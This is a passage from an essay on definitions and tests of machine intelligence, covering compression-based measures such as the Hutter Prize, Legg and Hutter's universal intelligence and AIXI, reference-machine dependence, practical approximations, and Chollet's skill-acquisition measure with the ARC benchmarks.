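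Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the C-test were intuitively reasonable, and in 2007 they considered its definition of intelligence the only formal one that had led to a usable test. But their warning about IQ tests also applies to the C-test. A machine could combine special methods for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, get a respectable IQ, and be nearly useless for anything else. We can usually assume that a person who is good at series is good at other things too, but we can't assume this about a program.

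### The Hutter Prize

Hutter launched a prize for compressing Wikipedia in 2006. Entrants originally had to compress 100 million bytes of text, but since 2020 they have had to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The prize's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, argues that the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia would have to "understand" all human knowledge.

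The Hutter Prize counts the size of the compression program as well as the compressed data. In the standard form of entry, the compressor produces an archive that recreates enwik9 exactly when run with no other input. The score is the size of the zipped compressor plus the archive, which includes the decompression code. If the decompressor's size didn't count, an entrant could store all of enwik9 in it and submit an empty data file, much as Block's machine stores its conversations in advance.

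Entries can't use graphics chips, and they are limited to 10 gigabytes of memory and roughly 50 hours on one core of the organisers' test machine. They must beat the record by at least 1%, and the prize is €500,000 multiplied by the percentage improvement. The organisers publish each entry for at least 30 days of public comment, and the winners have to release their source code.

Vladimir Ivanov set the current record in July 2026 with fx2-cmix-T, which brought the total to 100,424,672 bytes and won €37,300. Here is how it compares with some other programs on the same file:

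| Program | Total size | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a widely used compressor | 322.6 MB | 2.58 |
| phda9, the best prize-style program in 2019 | 116.7 MB | 0.93 |
| tufazip, a neural network | 105.4 MB | 0.84 |
| fx2-cmix-T | 100.4 MB | 0.80 |

The best total under the prize rules fell by 14% between 2019 and 2026. Over the same period, language models went from writing rambling paragraphs to doing long software projects. The contest results could reflect little of this progress because the rules exclude the large models responsible for it.

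It's also doubtful that a smaller file always comes from a more intelligent program. *cmix-obias*, which won €5,240 in July 2026, is a modified version of another winning entry. Its developer made the program run 76% faster through 15 optimisations and used the time saved to run a larger neural network. The optimisations were skilful engineering, but they reflect the developer's intelligence rather than the program's.

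Entrants can also tune a program to enwik9 so closely that it fails on every other file. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries have overfitted to that file, and asks whether they learn grammar and meaning or just formatting. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for general-purpose compressors, where such tuning is less of a worry.

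### Text models on pictures and sound

A program that compresses one kind of data well might have learned something general, or only patterns specific to that data. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter, tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text. Combined with arithmetic coding, Chinchilla reduced small pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

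These results suggested that a model could learn from text how to find patterns almost anywhere. Later work on audio makes this look much less likely. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) found that FLAC compressed nearly every type of recording better than the same general method did. For example, FLAC made 8-bit birdsong files about six times smaller, while the language model made them only about four times smaller. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely helped and often made compression worse.

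One of the two exceptions was SC09, a collection of spoken digits, where the language model made the files 1.8 times smaller and FLAC saved almost nothing. So the 2023 result may be correct for speech but not apply to music or recordings of birds. The audio experiments used smaller models than Chinchilla, and a larger one might do better. The evidence so far is that text models can apply some of their compression ability to sound, but that a simple program designed for sound usually compresses it better.

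### Compression and benchmark scores

If compression measures intelligence, models that compress better should also do better on other tasks. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared about 30 language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character, using text collected separately from the benchmarks. A model's average benchmark score was close to a linear function of its compression, with a correlation of about −0.95. (The correlation is negative because fewer bits means better compression.)

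This is good evidence that compression and intelligence are correlated in models of that kind. It doesn't show that they are the same thing, because training with more data and computing power improves both. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* also measures intelligence by average benchmark scores, so any flaws in the benchmarks affect its result.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) disputes that the relationship between compression and ability is linear. It argues that earlier work treated computer code as another natural language, although code has strict rules and explicit ways of expressing abstractions. For models that write code, it found a logarithmic relationship, which could look linear over a narrow range of models.

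The relationship may be even weaker for current models. After learning to predict text, they typically go through further training that rewards correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. This can raise benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting what people write, so two models with the same compression score might have very different abilities.

### Gzip and the meaning of a score

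Gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy and gives common symbols shorter codes. It has no built-in vocabulary or grammar rules, yet it reduces enwik9 to about a third of its size. Gzip would therefore count as intelligent if the ability to compress were sufficient for intelligence.

Supporters can reply that compression measures intelligence on a scale, with gzip near the bottom. This is reasonable, since a scale can include very low values, but it should also rank things in the right order. On most of the audio in the 2026 experiments, FLAC ranks above a language model that can answer questions and write programs. To avoid this, we have to average over many kinds of data and decide how much each kind counts, which is the same problem as choosing tasks for a performance test.

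Lossless compression also rewards programs for predicting details that hardly anyone considers important. A person who understands a lecture remembers the argument and forgets the coughs, but a lossless recording has to include every cough. The score therefore depends partly on how well a program models background noise.

### Counting the program

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Hutter Prize counts the model as part of the archive, so by its standard a Chinchilla archive of the one-gigabyte file enwik9 would be about 140 times larger than the original.

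Its ranking would change with enough data, because a program's size is counted only once, however much text it compresses. Suppose a 140-gigabyte model compresses text to 8% of its size and a tiny program compresses it to 10%. The model and its compressed text take up less space in total only when there are more than 7,000 gigabytes of text. Which program counts as more intelligent therefore depends on how much text the examiner happens to use.

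Smaller models do better when the model's size counts toward the compressed size. Tsai (2026) used language models without further training to compress enwik9 to about 18% of its original size, including the model. That is better than gzip's 32% but worse than the prize record of 10%.

He's program tufazip avoids storing its full set of trained parameters by learning as it goes. It starts with a small set of parameters that takes up 4.33 megabytes. After encoding each part of the file, it trains itself on that part before predicting the next. The decoder repeats the same training on the text it has recovered, so it ends up with the same 163 million parameters. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that this takes two Nvidia B200 chips about a week each way. He considers compression of a single file a concrete but limited measure of intelligence.

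The other option is to leave out the program's size and test the program on text written after its developers finished it, which it can't have memorised. This seems fairer to large models and matches how we treat people, since nobody adds the size of a reader's brain when measuring how well the reader predicts the next letter. But the test then needs a constant supply of new text, preferably not only in English. Haddadi and Teahan (2026) point out in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* that almost all research on language models as text compressors has used English.

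### Prediction without action

Even a perfect compressor only describes the data it is given. Legg and Hutter object to the C-test because doing well in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator". An agent's choices affect what happens next, and it can choose what to find out. For example, a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis orders a blood test, but a compression score doesn't measure the ability to choose the right test.

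Prediction can even conflict with acting well. Suppose a program learns to compress chess games between beginners. The better it gets, the more accurately it predicts their blunders, and if it plays the move it predicts is most likely, it will blunder too. To play well, it needs a goal, such as winning, and a way to search for moves that achieve it, including moves that beginners rarely make. It could then use its predictions to work out how an opponent might reply.

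Supporters of compression can accept this and say that prediction is the hard part, and that we need only add a goal and a rule for choosing actions. The history of language models partly supports this view. In 2007 Legg and Hutter thought it unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily translate into general-purpose AI, and developers have since built broadly capable systems from models that first learned to predict text. But they also had to train those models to follow instructions and solve problems, and to give them tools. A system's compression score doesn't measure how well it acts after these additions.

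## Intelligence as performance across all environments

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many of these describe an agent that interacts with its surroundings, succeeds at some goal, and adapts to different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter combined these features into a definition that covers action as well as prediction: intelligence is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

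Their wording is closer to the AI researchers' definitions than to the psychologists'. Lewis Terman, who produced the Stanford-Binet IQ test, defined intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking", which mentions neither goals nor environments. Legg and Hutter answer that their definition implicitly includes abilities such as learning and understanding, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. Their definition is a version of the performance criterion, since it does not require an agent to resemble a human.

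Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned the sentence into a formula. They call the quantity it defines universal intelligence.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent then chooses an action, which can depend on everything that has happened so far.

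Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the player gets a reward for guessing correctly. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two heads is right 64% of the time. An intelligent player would eventually notice this and switch to two heads.

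Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the goal to the agent, much as a trainer uses treats. We could explain the goal in words to a person, but not to a dog or a simple program.

They also had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 per round for 80 rounds as it explores, then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. With a discount factor of 0.95, however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game qualifies if its prize starts at 1/2 and halves each round. An agent that always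 guesses one head would then earn 0.5 in total, on average.

### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter include every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Each environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Solomonoff weighted programs in the same way for prediction.

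The reason for giving more weight to simple environments is Occam's razor. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring the simpler rule. Weighting simple environments more heavily similarly rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple explanations to be true.

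*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to making decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One can accept the razor as advice for an agent and still doubt that a test should give simple tasks more weight, because an examiner who already knows how every task works doesn't need to guess which explanation is true.

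The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over all the environments. Here is an example with only three:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
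| C | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.225 + 0.0375 + 0.0004, or about 0.263. The specialist scores 0.05 + 0.0125 + 0.0039, or about 0.066, because it earns most of its reward in environment C, which has very little weight. With equal weights, their totals would be close, at 1.6 for the generalist and 1.4 for the specialist.

### From random guessing to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked whether the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit any pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it does well in just one fairly complex environment. An agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation should score higher than both, since it can learn something in almost any environment.

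This agent still fails in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because it doesn't remember its last action. An agent that remembers the last two rounds can learn to alternate, but may fail at a game with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns much more. Only an agent that looks two rounds ahead will choose to climb, so such an agent ranks higher still.

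AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity as in the formula. After each round it updates these weights to fit what has happened. It considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the hypotheses. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

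*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the Legg-Hutter score as a continuum that runs up to AIXI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are regions of this continuum, so the paper doesn't need an exact threshold for either. The continuum is helpful, but we can place a real system on it only if somebody can estimate the system's score and people agree on how to weight the environments.

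### Changing the reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, just as a string's does. Suppose another machine gives environments A, B and C complexities of 8, 4 and 2 bits instead of 2, 4 and 8. The generalist then scores 0.0035 + 0.0375 + 0.025, or about 0.066, and the specialist scores 0.0008 + 0.0125 + 0.25, or about 0.263. They have swapped scores, although neither behaves differently in any environment.

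The largest change in complexity here is 6 bits, which is much less than the length of a real interpreter, so switching machines could easily cause it. Such changes are negligible for large files, but they matter for the universal measure because it gives the most weight to individual environments with very short programs.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that even AIXI can score close to the minimum if the choice of machine is unrestricted.

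One of their proofs works much like the example above:

1. Fix a version of AIXI and find the first action it takes.
2. Define an environment that pays nothing for ever after that action, and the maximum for ever after any other.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

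Leike and Hutter also showed how to make AIXI itself behave stupidly. AIXI's prior is the set of weights it gives to environments before it has any evidence. What they call a dogmatic prior gives heavy weight to environments in which AIXI gets no more reward once it departs from some fixed policy. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees the same things it would see if departing were safe, so it never learns otherwise. It will depart only when it expects almost no reward from continuing. The policy can be any that a computer could follow, including doing nothing.

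A bad prior does less harm to a predictor than to an agent. A predictor receives data whatever it predicts, and the data eventually correct it, but an agent may never take the action that would correct its mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making the agent explore more can ease the problem. More exploration does not fix the intelligence measure, however, because its weights still depend on the reference machine.

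Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but excluding them requires a rule for identifying natural machines, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried to find the machines that other machines can simulate most easily, and proved that his method has no solution. Another idea is to require that the machine and some ordinary one can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. But a machine with a dogmatic prior may need only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. This rule also requires us to choose which machine counts as ordinary.

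Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and penalizes a rival for doing something else. So if two agents get different results in even one environment, either can rank higher, depending on the choice of reference machine.

I.e., the formula doesn't provide an objective ranking of agents by itself.

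Legg and Hutter's measure can rank agents only after somebody has chosen a reference machine, much as a benchmark can rank them only after somebody has chosen the tasks. They are therefore wrong to claim that the measure doesn't depend on any subjective criteria. Experiments would have to show whether the rankings differ much between the machines people would actually choose.

Adding the results together at all is also a subjective choice. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that weighting environments assumes that they are comparable and that one number can summarise them. Someone who thinks that skill at chess and skill at comforting a friend have no common scale would reject the formula whatever the machine.

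### Computability and computing cost

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because the formula includes Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can check a real sequence for only some patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all.

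This is a good defence of the definition, but it leaves the problem of choosing an approximation. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls the measure practically uncomputable and replaces it with a finite list of weighted tasks. The replacement is easy to calculate, but it is an ordinary benchmark, and someone has to justify the tasks and weights.

Another objection is that the formula ignores how much computing an agent needs. Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes Wang as following Legg and Hutter, with an emphasis on adaptation, but their formula, unlike his definition, puts no limit on resources. Legg and Hutter answer that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a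 human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Legg and Hutter are right about the rat, but time is harder to dismiss than brain size. In their framework the environment waits for the agent's next action, so an agent that thinks for a million years before each move can get a perfect score, even though it would fail in most real situations. They could include time pressure in some environments, but they would have to change the rule that the agent and environment take turns.

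Because the definition ignores the computing resources an agent uses, it also counts Block's lookup machine as intelligent. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score as close to AIXI as we like by storing AIXI's actions for enough of the early rounds in a table, at least if later rewards are discounted. Legg and Hutter are content to call such a table intelligent, because they care only about how well it works. They take the same view of Searle's room, and say that understanding matters only so far as it affects performance. Anyone persuaded by Block will think this refutes their definition, and Legg and Hutter can reply only that they mean something different by "intelligence".

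### Goals as rewards

The formula measures success by a single number that comes from outside the agent. Humans differ somewhat, since pain and pleasure arise inside us. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the world, but they consider it enough to make this system part of the environment. Giving the agent full control of its own rewards wouldn't work, because it could just give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

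Using rewards also makes it hard to tell whether an agent did badly because it couldn't solve the problem or because it hadn't worked out what the problem was. Psychologists who test animals have the same difficulty.

A worse problem is that an agent may not be trying to get the reward. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. It has the lowest score of any agent, although getting very little reward everywhere is just as hard as getting a lot. As with the witness who adds incorrectly on purpose, behaviour reveals an ability only if we know what the agent is trying to do. Legg and Hutter can say they are measuring how useful an agent's abilities are for the goals we set, but then a low score isn't evidence of low intelligence.

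### Trivial environments

The weights may also give too much importance to environments with almost nothing to learn. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. Someone very good at hard problems but careless with easy ones would score badly.

The 95% figure seems to come from assuming that the total weight halves with each extra bit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 is about 94%. That would be right if there were one environment of each complexity. But the number of possible programs grows with their length, so complex environments can together have a good deal of weight, even though each has very little.

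The objection still applies to any particular environment that people care about. An agent that gets no reward at all in an environment with a complexity of 100 bits loses at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from its score. Turing's imitation game is one of Legg and Hutter's environments if winning earns a reward. A program that behaves like a human interrogator is presumably very long, so a machine could lose every game with almost no effect on its universal intelligence. Failing at running a shop or treating a patient would presumably have just as little effect.

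Legg and Hutter would answer that an agent good at a huge range of simple environments has to be a general learner, and so will probably handle tasks involving shops and patients too. That may be true of agents close to AIXI, but it is much less certain for agents we can build, which have limited memory and time.

### Running the measure on random programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs, used each as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. This gives each environment roughly the right weight without having to calculate its complexity, because each extra bit halves the chance of generating a given program.

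Their reference machine was a version of BF, a programming language whose eight symbols are simple instructions, such as moving along a tape or adding one to a number. They added a symbol that produces random values, and discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran every program twice, once with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

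They tested six kinds of agent, usually on 10,000 programs each. Here they are from lowest to highest score, when each agent had 100,000 rounds in every environment:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward |
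| HLQ(λ) | Also adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation to AIXI |

Legg and Veness expected this order, and it stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or the layout of the output. MC-AIXI did relatively worse with fewer rounds, apparently because its more complicated model takes longer to learn. More simulations consistently raised its score.

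The results show that a practical version of the measure can rank agents sensibly using a simple machine that nobody designed to favour any of them. They are weaker evidence on whether the choice of machine matters, because Legg and Veness tried only one machine with minor variations. The agents were also mostly improved versions of one another, so many other tests would probably have ranked them in the same order.

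Almost 40% of the usable programs in the experiment had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more, so short programs dominated less than the figure of 95% suggests. The longer programs weren't necessarily better tests, however. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found that many with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for any person, animal or machine, whatever its intelligence or speed. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate of intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs.

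Their main change was to replace the fixed weights with a test that adapts to the agent. A capable agent moves on to more complex environments instead of spending most of the test on trivial ones. They also replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure and designed versions of the test that account for the agent's speed.

They also restricted the environments. An environment has to respond quickly to what the agent does, and a random agent's expected score has to be zero. In a class of environments that Hernández-Orallo designed for the test, no action can trap the agent in a state where its later choices make no difference to its reward. This excludes the environments that Leike and Hutter used to make AIXI fail. It also excludes an important feature of the real world, where some mistakes are permanent and an intelligent agent takes care to avoid them.

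### People against a simple algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. Their version didn't adapt to the examinee or measure speed.

Players moved between coloured squares on a screen. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the same squares in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. Neutral symbols represented the characters, so players had to work out which was which. Each test had seven environments of three to nine squares, and 350 moves in total.

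On a scale from −1 to 1, people scored 0.237 on average and Q-learning scored 0.259, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A small experiment can miss a real difference, but the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. A large human advantage on this test is therefore unlikely.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues said that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the test must therefore have missed the real difference between it and people. This is a problem of construct validity. Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, so a test on which it scores the same as university staff isn't measuring what people usually mean by intelligence.

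The result is partly due to this particular version of the test. The researchers had chosen good settings for Q-learning by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same kind, while the people had no such practice. The environments were also much less varied than the set of all computable ones, so the result doesn't directly refute Legg and Hutter's definition.

But the researchers thought the main problem was how they had chosen the environments. Weighting by simplicity produces mostly short, arbitrary patterns, which give the test-taker little chance to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other agents that react. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the random structure of these environments suited algorithms better than people. The test left out most of what people are good at, as one would expect from the objection about trivial environments.

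Legg and Hutter had allowed for a result like this in 2007, when they wrote that humans are quite specialised and might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. A defender of the formula could therefore accept the tie. But doing so would weaken Legg and Hutter's main argument, which was that the formula captures what experts mean by intelligence, because most of those experts were describing humans.

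### Language models as reference machines

The debate about reference machines has revived now that a language model can serve as one. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, rebuilt his C-test of series completion with a language model as the reference machine and short prompts in ordinary English as the programs, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A series that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia is easy if a simple prompt is enough to make the model continue it correctly. A prompt's complexity is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions, given the start of the series, plus the logarithm of the number of words or pieces of words the model processes and produces when it runs the prompt.

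This replaces an arbitrary machine with one that has absorbed a great deal of human culture, so what counts as simple is closer to what people find simple. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the culture is mostly Western and the language English. The test is therefore less universal than Legg and Hutter wanted, but its questions mean something to people.

It also lets an examiner use a weak model to set questions for stronger ones. The examiner starts with a rule and generates the series from it, so the reference model only has to follow a hint, while the model taking the test has to discover the rule. Hernández-Orallo used Qwen3-14B, a small model, as the reference machine. He got 51 usable questions from 151 candidates and gave them to 12 language models. More complex questions were harder, with a correlation of −0.79 between complexity and success. For the ten models with a score on the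 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, ability as measured by the test had a correlation of 0.76 with the index score.

The choice of reference machine still matters. The models can be compared by the complexity at which their estimated accuracy falls to one third. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, this was 105 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With Phi-4, another small model, it was 97 for Claude and 125 for Gemini, which reversed their order. The strongest and weakest models stayed near the top and bottom of the ranking. Phi-4 produced only 38 usable questions, so the reversal could be due to chance, but it is the same kind of change as in the example with the generalist and the specialist.

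So far the new test uses only series, and a model taking it doesn't have to explore or plan. Hernández-Orallo suggests adding small games and measuring the complexity of each game's solution, whereas Legg and Hutter use the complexity of its description. Judged by its solution, an elaborate game that anyone could win by pressing the same button repeatedly would count as easy.

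## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

An agent's universal intelligence depends on how much reward it earns, regardless of how much it knew at the start. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a measure that accounts for this prior knowledge.

### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a program as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or providing almost unlimited practice. The makers of a calculator, for example, build in the rules of arithmetic. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself can play more games in a week than a person could in a lifetime.

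Skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program, because people aren't born knowing chess and must use general abilities to learn it well. Chollet used this difference to defend people accused of the AI effect. In his view, the programmers showed intelligence when they built the chess program, and the program is only what they produced. Block said much the same about the puns in his lookup machine. Chollet concluded that skill at a task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

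### The measure

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. If we leave out some weights, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The terms have these meanings:

- Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task.
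- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If someone who had the system to work from would need only 800 more bits to write that program, the priors are 0.2.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives as it learns, again as a share of the solution.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when we combine what the system knew at the start with the simplest program that gets all the training examples right. It is 0 if nothing in the final test requires going beyond these.

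Suppose two learners reach the same score on a new game. One needs 10 rounds of practice, and the other needs 100 rounds because it keeps missing what the earlier ones could have taught it. Information that a learner fails to absorb counts again when it comes up again, so the slow learner's experience can add up to more than 1. Here are some made-up figures for the two learners and for a program that has the solution built in:

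| System | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Built-in solution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner scores four times as much as the slow one for the same skill. The third program scores zero because it had nothing left to work out, and Block's lookup machine would score zero for the same reason.

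Chollet didn't claim that this was the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. This doubt has some support, because someone who can't form lasting memories after a brain injury can't learn a trade but may still reason well about a problem in front of them. Chollet could answer that reasoning about an unfamiliar problem is a quick form of learning, though that stretches the meaning of "learning".

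### An ARC puzzle

The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, and Chollet thought fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He suggested comparing people and machines on tasks that require the same few priors and allow the same small amount of practice. He made 1,000 puzzles of this kind, including 200 that he kept private, and called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). People now call this first version ARC-AGI-1.

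Here is how one type of puzzle works:

1. The test-taker sees a pair of grids made of coloured squares. In the first grid, a red shape and a blue shape are some distance apart. In the second, the red shape touches the blue one.
2. A few more pairs show the same change with the shapes in different places.
3. The test-taker looks for a rule that fits every pair. "Move the red shape three squares to the right" might fit the first pair but not the others. "Move the red shape towards the blue one until they touch" fits them all.
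4. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, choosing its size and the colour of every square. A single wrong square makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts, and after each one the test-taker learned only whether it was right.

The puzzles don't use words or pictures of familiar things. They assume only "core knowledge", a small set of basic ideas that Chollet took to be close to innate in humans:

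- Objects: squares that touch or share a colour can form an object. An object persists when something covers part of it, and it can affect other objects by touching them.
- Goals: a change can look like the work of something with an aim, such as a line that finds an efficient way round obstacles.
- Numbers: people can count, compare, add and subtract small quantities, up to about ten.
- Geometry: people recognise lines, symmetry, rotation, changes of size, and whether something is inside or outside a boundary.

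Chollet said a machine with human-level results on ARC would be able to learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this claim highly speculative and admitted he had not shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

### Buying ARC scores

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest entry had reached 53.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run these contests. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so well that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) told readers to update all their intuitions about AI.

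ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required longer chains of reasoning, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol stands for. A typical puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an ARC Prize figure of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's grand prize in December 2026 with a system that scored 91.25% and can run offline.

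The foundation believes that scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 come partly from training on many similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. By repeating this millions of times, the developer can cover most of the kinds of puzzle that might appear on the test. In 2019 Chollet warned against using tasks for which people can generate new examples at will.

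The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. In the model's reasoning, 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training contributed to its score.

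### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

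There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation made the hidden games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practising on the public games would help less.

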